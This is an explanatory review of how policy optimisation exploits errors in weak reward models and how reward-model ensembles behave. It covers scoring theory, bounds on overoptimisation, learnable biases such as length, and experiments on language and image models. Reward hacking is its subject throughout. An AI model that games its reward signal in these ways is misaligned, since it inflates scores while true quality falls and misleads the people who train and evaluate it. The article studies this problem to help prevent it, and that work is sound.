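# Weak reward models: how policy optimisation exploits them, and what they do to an ensemble

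## Reward models, ensembles and what makes a reward model weak

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an output, such as a written answer or a picture, a score meant to represent human preference or quality. Developers use one because people cannot judge every output a generator produces during training. The generator, called the policy, trains to raise the score. When the reward model has learned from human choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models differ in how well they predict human judgement, and many training runs now use several at once, so a weak one can affect the result alongside better ones.

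### Learning a score from pairs

The training data for a reward model usually consist of prompts, two outputs for each prompt, and a record of which output a person preferred. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) writes it as the sigmoid function of the difference between two scores:

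P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The correction to the gap between the scores is also almost three times as large if the person chose B.

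The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change the fit to the data. A raw score therefore means nothing on its own, and two reward models trained on the same votes can score the same responses at quite different levels.

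Reward models vary widely in size. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image reward model with 27 billion parameters, trained on about 5 million human votes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses text reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which ordered 60 to 75% of held-out pairs correctly. Human annotators typically agree with one another at about the same rate, so no reward model can match human labels perfectly.

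### How a policy trains against the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective, which the training run maximises:

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. When λ is high, the policy stays close to the initial model and keeps the abilities it had. When λ is zero, the policy is optimised for reward alone.

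Image generators allow a more direct method, because a picture is a grid of continuous values. One can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and pass that gradient back through the reward model into the generator's parameters. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with DRaFT-K, sending the gradient through only the last two of the steps that turn noise into a picture. The method does not work directly on text, because text consists of discrete tokens.

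A developer can also use the reward model to choose training pairs. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy then trains to make a higher-ranked output more probable relative to a lower-ranked one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known rule for this training step. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

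These methods differ in how hard they can search for a reward model's errors. Best-of-n can only pick from what the initial policy already produces, and its distance from that policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.8 for n = 16. Coste and colleagues went as far as n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, and stopped there because each further nat multiplies the compute needed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that if a reward model's errors have thin tails (very large errors are very rare), the amount that searching adds to the model's overestimate of the chosen response grows no faster than the square root of log n. Going from 16 candidates to 12,500 raises that limit by a factor of only 1.8.

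Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Each update changes the policy that produces the next batch of outputs, so over thousands of steps the search can reach outputs that the initial model would almost never have produced. Most of the reinforcement learning runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below a KL divergence of 150, but they calculated it differently for those runs, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 8.4 nats of best-of-n. Training on ranked pairs lies in between. A fixed set of pairs limits the search to the outputs in that set, while fresh pairs at every round bring it close to reinforcement learning. Following gradients through the reward model is the most direct form of search, because the derivative gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, whether or not a person would see any improvement there, and a high-scoring output does not have to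 turn up by chance. This ordering is inferred from how the methods work rather than measured, and a strong KL penalty or an early stop can reverse it in practice.

### Reward hacking and the reasons for an ensemble

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, is a rise in the reward model's score while true quality stagnates or falls. It normally begins after a period of real improvement. When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined. Images from a run with additional rewards still had recognisable faults. One had garbled lettering on a napkin although the prompt had asked for no text, and the style drifted towards photorealism when the prompt had specified that of a storybook illustrator.

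One common response is to use an ensemble, in which a formula combines the scores of several reward models, called members, into one training signal. Developers build ensembles for two different reasons, and what counts as a weak member depends on the reason.

The first reason to use an ensemble is to cancel errors. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, in the hope that when one model overrated an output, the other four would score it more accurately. This works for errors specific to individual models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that some forms of reward hacking survive because all the members make similar errors, which averaging cannot remove. The members of this kind of ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing, so a poor member is one that measures it less accurately.

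The other reason is coverage, since members can measure different qualities. Ban and colleagues combined their preference model, which captures general appeal and composition, with a faithfulness reward that checks whether the picture contains what the prompt describes. A language model broke 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share of a picture's questions that a second model answers with yes. These two members often disagree without either being wrong, because a beautiful picture can leave out half of what the prompt describes. Removing the weaker member of such an ensemble also removes the only check on the quality that member measured.

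### Three senses of "weak"

"Weak" most commonly means that a reward model has low accuracy on human preference pairs, so it often gives the higher score to the output that people liked less. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ba and colleagues tested four image reward models on two preference datasets. The two they called weak were CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its caption, at 60.3%, and HPS, which was trained on human preferences, at 72.9%. The two they called strong, ICT and HP, reached 87.6% and 88.5%. Several of the same researchers had built ICT, HP and one of the two datasets, which may have favoured the strong models. CLIP's accuracy is also low partly because it measures only the match between text and picture, while people consider many other qualities.

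Poor calibration is a separate defect. When a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. A reward model's scores can also be uneven across prompts, so that the same gain in score moves a response far up the ranking on one prompt and only slightly on another. *InfAlign* (2024) compared the scores of 100 responses with their ranks on each of ten prompts and found that the two diverged on most prompts, by varying amounts.

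A reward model may also be unreliable on outputs unlike its training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the summaries into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and ECE rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. Translating only the prompts reduced accuracy much less, to 70.3%, and slightly improved ECE. Greater sensitivity to changes in the responses is bad for policy optimisation, because training changes the responses and not the prompts. The researchers also scrambled words at random. Calibration was worst under mild scrambling, where accuracy dropped faster than confidence, and recovered once the text was close to nonsense. They studied only one reward model on one task, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

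Not every reward model deteriorates when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward calibrated on answers from four language models and then frozen. During 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a fifth model, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of that model's answers. The run was short, but it shows that a new policy does not by itself make a reward model unreliable, so reliability on new outputs has to be tested.

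A reward model can be weak in one of these senses and sound in another. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained reward models to judge whether a coding agent had solved a software problem, and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. Two of the resulting models look like this when they judge attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes to failures in training | Ranking ability (AUC) | Problems solved with best-of-32 | ECE |
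|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 70.2% | 0.157 |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 70.6% | 0.541 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The two models do equally well on AUC and in best-of-32 selection, but the second model's calibration error is more than three times as large. Its labels came from software tests rather than human preferences, but a model can rank well and be poorly calibrated wherever its labels come from.

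### Why scale matters once scores are added

For best-of-n with one reward model, the fault in the bottom row is harmless, because multiplying all the scores by ten, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the same output with the highest score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) takes learning the reward up to an order-preserving transformation as the goal of reward modelling, since that is enough to identify the best response. The fault can matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward while λ stays fixed has the same effect as halving λ, so the policy moves further from its starting point unless the training procedure standardises the rewards first.

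In a sum, scale decides the winner. Take two outputs and two members:

| | Output X | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | **1.1** | 1.0 |
| Sum with member 2 doubled | 1.4 | **1.5** |

Doubling member 2's scores leaves its own ranking unchanged but reverses the ensemble's choice. A member with scaled-up scores effectively has a larger weight than it was assigned. Adding a constant to one member's scores for a prompt does not change the choice when the ensemble sums scores, because every candidate gains equally, but it can under other formulas, such as taking the lowest score.

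Real reward models differ in scale by far more than a factor of two. Partway through training, Ba and colleagues recorded how much each of their four models' scores varied among images for the same prompt. The standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.09 for ICT and 0.0005 to 0.0009 for HP. If one chose among those images by summing the raw scores, HP would have almost no effect on the choice, even though it is the most accurate of the four at predicting human preference.

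Ban and colleagues deal with this by standardising each reward before adding it, subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. That equalises the spread but does not calibrate the scores. Afrin and Shihab caution that even replacing scores with ranks does not by itself justify adding them across members, and recommend fitting each member's scores to a common target on held-out data. Combining rewards badly can also do damage when no member is weak. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards whichever reward is easiest to raise, even when each reward is valid.

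### Misleading signals and missing ones

Low accuracy can make a reward model misleading, meaning that changes which raise its score don't raise quality, or even lower it. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how misleading the model is. A model could reach 60% by ranking a fifth of all pairs correctly and guessing at random on the rest, or by being consistently right on 60% and consistently wrong on 40%. The second model is more dangerous to train against if its errors follow a pattern, such as a bias towards saturated colours, because the policy can learn the pattern and apply it to every prompt. Random errors have no pattern to learn, although best-of-n can still select an output that scored well by chance.

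A reward model can also fail by giving nearly equal scores to the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce for a prompt, which leaves the policy with little signal to learn from. Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores reward variance. They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve true quality than an almost wholly inaccurate one. Variance depends on the policy as well, so a reward model that clearly separates one policy's outputs may give nearly equal scores to another's.

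The two faults need different treatment in an ensemble. A misleading member pushes the policy in a wrong direction, and giving it more weight makes this worse. A member whose scores barely vary has little effect on which outputs the ensemble favours, so the ensemble loses most of what that member was meant to measure. Standardisation can turn the second fault into the first, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges whatever differences remain. In a model like HP, those differences probably carry real information about human preference, but if a member has no basis for distinguishing the outputs, they are noise, and standardisation puts that noise on the same scale as the other members' scores.

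## Why optimisation finds the errors of a reward model

An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting outputs by score alone therefore favours overrated outputs as well as good ones. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur and on whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the reward model badly overrates.

### The score as quality plus error

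The simplest model splits the score in two:

score = true quality + error

A reward model's error is positive when it overrates an output and negative when it underrates one. The error may average zero over all outputs of the initial policy, but it does not average zero over the winners of best-of-n. If two candidates are equally good, the one with the larger error wins. A worse candidate also beats a better one whenever the difference in their errors, in its favour, is larger than the difference in their quality.

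Normal distributions make the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both average zero, that quality has a standard deviation of 1, and that error has a standard deviation of σ. The score then has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √(1 + σ²). Quality makes up a share 1/(1 + σ²) of that score on average, and error makes up the rest:

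expected quality of the winner = 1.77 / √(1 + σ²)

expected error of the winner = 1.77 × σ² / √(1 + σ²)

| Standard deviation of error | Pairs ordered correctly | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The reward model in the bottom row picks an output half as good as the middle row's pick and gives it twice the score. Its 65% accuracy is within the range of the text reward models that Coste and colleagues used.

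With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the expected maximum rises to 3.24 standard deviations. With the smaller error, the winner's expected quality rises to 2.90 and its expected error to 0.72. With the larger error, they rise to 1.45 and 5.80. In both cases quality is nearly double what it was with 16 candidates. Independent normal error slows improvement and inflates the score, but drawing more candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality.

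### Bounds for a finite search

Afrin and Shihab bound both kinds of damage without assuming that quality is normally distributed. For K candidates answering one prompt, they prove that

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

expected lost quality ≤ 2 × √(2v log K)

Overstatement is the chosen answer's score minus its quality. Lost quality is the difference in quality between the chosen answer and the best of the K candidate answers. The constant b is the amount the reward model adds to the score of every answer to the prompt. It drops out of the second bound because it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. The number v limits the spread of the errors. For normal errors it is their variance, and for an ensemble it is the variance of the combined error.

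Both bounds are loose in the worked example. With σ = 2 and 16 candidates, they allow an overstatement of up to 4.71 and a quality loss of up to 9.42, but the actual values are 3.16 and 0.98. In simulations with normal errors across 120 settings, Afrin and Shihab found that the overstatement was at most 56% of its bound and the quality loss was at most 12% of its bound.

The theorem assumes that scores and quality share a common scale, that errors average zero after b is subtracted, and that errors are sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. It doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, so it is more general than the worked example. But it is also less reassuring, because the permitted loss grows with K and could exceed the search's entire gain. The tail condition is also hard to check. Afrin and Shihab derived an alternative that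 estimates the spread from data, and tried it on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The bound was too wide to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

A search that reacts to earlier scores must meet a stricter condition. The next candidate's error must still average zero and have the same thin tails, given everything observed so far. Policy training can easily break this condition. Once a policy has moved towards long answers because they scored well, its next answer will probably be long too, and if the reward model overrates length, its error on that answer is predictably positive. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude policies that keep changing in response to the evaluator, unless one can show that the condition still holds.

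### How quality can rise and then fall

Correlation between quality and error does not by itself produce the usual course of reward hacking. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal quality and error with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average quality of outputs that score above m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

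They assume that quality varies more than error does, which keeps the fraction positive, so quality keeps rising with the threshold. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. However, such a reward model would order only about 39% of the initial policy's pairs correctly, and optimising against it would lower quality from the first step. If quality and error are jointly normal, quality either rises throughout or falls throughout as the threshold increases.

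Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero among outputs above the threshold, even while their average quality keeps rising. A weak correlation among the best-scoring outputs therefore does not prove that further optimisation will lower quality.

For quality to rise and then fall, the errors at the top of the score range must differ from those lower down. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three possible outputs:

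| Output | Probability under the initial policy | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If one draws pairs of different outputs from the initial policy, this reward model orders 92% of them correctly. It fails only when the rare output turns up. Best-of-n makes that more likely with every extra draw:

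| n | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Up to four draws, each extra draw mainly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. After that, almost every set already contains a good output, so a further draw mainly adds another chance of drawing the overrated one. The score keeps rising by ever smaller amounts, so you can't tell from the score that quality has collapsed.

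How soon optimisation starts to reduce quality depends on which outputs the reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact results of best-of-n, up to n = 4,096, for two reward models with the same largest error. One overrates outputs that are rare at first, and quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. The other has its largest error on an output that is already common, so quality falls from the start. A short trial run would reveal the second model's fault, but could make optimising against the first look successful.

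### Heavy-tailed error

The bounds of Afrin and Shihab fail if huge errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers error that is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, where quality has much thinner tails. It proves that as the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that pass returns to the initial policy's average, which erases all the gains from moderate selection. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so it carries no information about quality.

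A KL penalty does not prevent this. If a reward model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 attempts gives at least the same gain with only 0.0003 nats. The penalty can thus be almost zero while nearly all the policy's outputs are no better than before. If scores were normally distributed, producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of attempts would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

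Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores on sampled text were mostly close to a normal distribution, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best sequence it found for 1% of outputs would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add more than 13 nats of KL divergence. These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for reward hacking with these two models, but don't rule them out, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

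A heavy tail can also come from a badly chosen scale. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with the sign kept. They used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which are more severe for large increases in an output's probability, gave steadier results. The transformation does not change the order of the scores, so best-of-n still chooses the same output. A reward model can therefore become easier to exploit in reinforcement learning without losing ranking accuracy. However, the heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang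 and colleagues do not claim that the original scores had them.

Best-of-n is less exposed than KL-penalised training because it can select an extreme output only if it has already drawn it. Zhang and colleagues show that the gain in score grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones. Going from 16 to 12,500 candidates multiplies this limit by about 1.8 with normal-like tails and by about 12 when θ = ½. The limit applies to the score and does not guarantee quality.

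Readers of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the same theory, objected that a policy normally has to produce some outputs with enormous scores during training before it can learn from them, and anyone monitoring the scores could spot these outliers. The criticism was accepted in the reply, and the post now calls the problem difficult to detect instead of impossible. The remaining worry was about future training methods that optimise more strongly or hide their internal rewards from people. It was also conceded in the discussion that assuming error and quality are independent is unrealistic.

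The result can be worse if the error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors fall mainly on poor outputs. As the threshold rises, average quality then falls to its lowest possible value instead of returning to the initial average. Optimisation can also fail when errors have thin tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all others without error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but outputs scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and those scoring above 4 average 0.32, because nearly all of the latter are mediocre outputs with a large positive error. At still higher thresholds the average rises slowly towards 1 (Kwa and colleagues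 give the limit as 0), so even an unlimited search would gain little.

### Biases that a policy can learn

The examples so far treat the outputs as a fixed pool. Once the policy itself changes, it matters whether an error follows a pattern.

Policy optimisation amplifies errors that a reward model repeats across outputs. If the model overrates length, or vivid colour in pictures, it makes the same mistake on every prompt, and each update pushes the policy further in that direction. If it instead adds fresh random noise to every score, the noise pushes the policy in different directions, and its effects largely cancel over many updates. Much the same happens when the error is fixed for each output but unrelated between similar outputs, because a policy seldom writes the same long answer twice and an undeserved high score for one answer has little effect on the next.

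A bias that pushes every update in the same direction by b adds up to bT after T updates, while independent random noise of size s per update typically adds up to s√T. If the noise in one update is ten times the bias, the two totals are equal after 100 updates, and after 10,000 the accumulated bias is ten times the accumulated noise. In real training the bias is not constant and the noise is not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. They explain why a bias too small to matter in a single best-of-16 choice can dominate a long training run.

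The equation for policy gradients shows how a bias spreads to outputs that the policy has hardly ever produced. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified language model in which a number called a logit determines each output's probability. The logit of output y changes at the rate

sum over all outputs z of: probability of z × (score of z − average score) × similarity of z and y

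If long answers score above average, the similarity term also raises the logits of even longer ones. The policy then produces more of those, the reward model overrates them too, and the process continues. An isolated error is not reinforced in this way. In the three-output example, if the outputs have nothing in common, the good output's logit initially rises about 19 times as fast as that of the rare overrated one, because the policy produces the good output much more often. The same error would already have led best-of-64 to choose the wrong output.

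Shang and colleagues prove more generally that errors confined to sufficiently improbable outputs barely change the course of training. The proof covers a single prompt and exact gradients. The protection is temporary, because the probability below which errors on an output have little effect shrinks exponentially with training time. The paper also shows that some errors help. A policy can stall for a very long time around a mediocre output that it produces often, and a reward model that underrates this output can help the policy move on to a better one.

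Training runs show clear signs of learnable bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisers trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too wordy. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused a few formulaic answer formats. The opposite changes in length suggest that they came from the reward models' biases rather than from a general tendency of reinforcement learning to lengthen or shorten text.

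Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to explain a mismatch between their theory and earlier evidence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that quality eventually falls when a policy optimises a small reward model, whereas the theory predicts no such fall if the error is thin-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think that outputs with large errors probably activate features of the reward model that people dislike. They say it is also possible that the reward models in the earlier work had heavier tails than the open reward models they tested.

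### Outputs that the test set does not contain

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, often written by other models. Razin and colleagues point out that during training, the reward model scores only what the current policy produces. If those outputs differ much from the test set, the measured accuracy may be misleading, and the difference tends to grow as training continues. A KL penalty slows this change but does not correct the reward model's errors. It may not even keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the human comparisons in that training data often come from a different generator.

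Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect by training 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each, which differed only in their random seeds. The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For summaries, the accuracy of the mid-sized models averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 candidates, they disagreed more than half the time on the summarisation and assistant tasks, and each scored the other's choices well below the other's own scores. Reinforcement learning on summaries reduced the agreement between the models' rankings further, especially with a weak KL penalty. The test results had not shown which models would be reliable on the new outputs.

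Even a test set drawn from the initial policy can miss an error that training will find. Suppose one in 100,000 of the policy's outputs is of a kind that the reward model badly overrates. A test set of 10,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none. A training run that samples a million outputs would include about ten, even if the policy never changed. If these outputs share features with more common ones that also score well, they will become more frequent with each update.

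Benchmark scores still have some value, though they seem to be more useful for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which asked the model to pick one correct answer out of four. The scores correlated strongly with performance in best-of-n, where the outputs still come from the initial policy. They were helpful but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, where performance could drop considerably if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. The highest-scoring reward model was therefore not always the best one to train with.

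Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy test by giving less weight to ranking mistakes that should have little influence on training from a particular initial policy. Across several datasets and the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, the adjusted accuracy usually predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with that performance was still weak in some cases.

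## Whether weaker reward models are exploited more: the experiments

The direct way to test whether policies exploit weaker reward models more is to train the same policy against reward models of different quality, then judge the results with a measure not used in training. In experiments with language models, quality fell further and sooner when the reward model was less accurate, as long as the reward models differed only in size or amount of training data. Among image reward models from different developers, accuracy has been a much less reliable predictor of exploitation.

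### Smaller copies of one judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure overoptimisation, which researchers had often seen but not measured carefully. Human ratings would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and treated the gold score as true quality.

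The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fit the curves well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they are:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α governs the early rise and β the losses that build up later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial rather than deriving them. They chose the first one using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

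The effect of size shows up mainly in β, which fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every proxy, so small and large proxies gave similar early gains, but the gold score peaked sooner and lower with the small ones. Small changes in β matter a great deal. If α is 1 and β is one third, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at a gold score of 2.5 and a KL divergence of 55 nats. Raising β by a fifth, to 0.4, lowers the peak to 1.8 and brings it forward to 20 nats. (These coefficients are invented for illustration.)

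More training data had a similar effect to greater size. A proxy with 12 million parameters gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation when it was trained on more comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data.

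A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated the effect of covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each round. If α and β stayed constant, the final gold score would be higher by β × d × log k. This gain would be largest for weak proxies, because their β is larger.

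These experiments are the best evidence that policies exploit weaker reward models more, but they cover only a narrow kind of weakness. Every proxy was an imperfect copy of the same gold reward model, and all the reward models, including the gold one, had the GPT-3 architecture. The results cannot reveal an error that the gold model shares with its proxies. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason the findings might not transfer to real settings, and note that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also excluded two even smaller proxies, which performed near chance and did not follow the trend.

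### How much more data can achieve

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that

greatest possible gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response is relevant to the current prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also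 implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget brings no further gain.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve following √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve following log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain for that proxy. The peak still grew slowly when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

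They did not train a policy. Their second method imitates ideal KL-penalised training by reweighting responses that the initial policy had already produced. The formula therefore remains untested for reinforcement learning that produces new kinds of output.

The proof also helps to explain why quality falls after its peak instead of levelling off. It uses a reward model that scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons. Raising the average score from such a model also raises average quality, so average quality could level off but could not fall. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured therefore suggest that their proxies score some responses too highly where the data hardly cover them.

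### Four reward models and one image generator

Ba and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on each of their four reward models separately. They used 5,000 prompts, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and compared the new images with the original generator's on different prompts. In the paper's appendix, they assume that weak reward models are prone to hacking and that strong ones stabilise training. In the main text, they say the experiments confirm this, but the results for single reward models give it little support.

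The clearest sign of trouble with a weak model comes from a run that used CLIP as the only reward. For the first 200 steps, the scores from the other three models barely changed. By step 400, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Ba and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between matching the prompt, which CLIP and ICT measure, and human preference, which HPS and HP measure. It could also be reward hacking, since they describe blurred, pixelated texture as CLIP's typical fault. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but if the images were becoming blurred, the ICT score rose anyway, despite that model's high accuracy.

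Ba and colleagues introduce two measures to compare the runs. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of images that beat the untrained generator's image on every reward in a set, and the joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share that lose on every reward. The table gives both rates for all four rewards. The column for the other three rewards is an average calculated from the published win rates.

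| Trained on | Preference accuracy | Wins on that reward | Average wins on the other three | JDR | JCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 52.6% | 47.6% | 8.09% | 9.07% |
| HPS | 72.9% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| ICT | 87.6% | 57.0% | 44.2% | 7.66% | 10.17% |
| HP | 88.5% | 90.3% | 51.3% | 13.73% | 4.11% |

Training on the strong ICT gave the highest joint collapse rate, and training on the weaker HPS gave the lowest. This is the opposite of what the assumption predicts for these two models.

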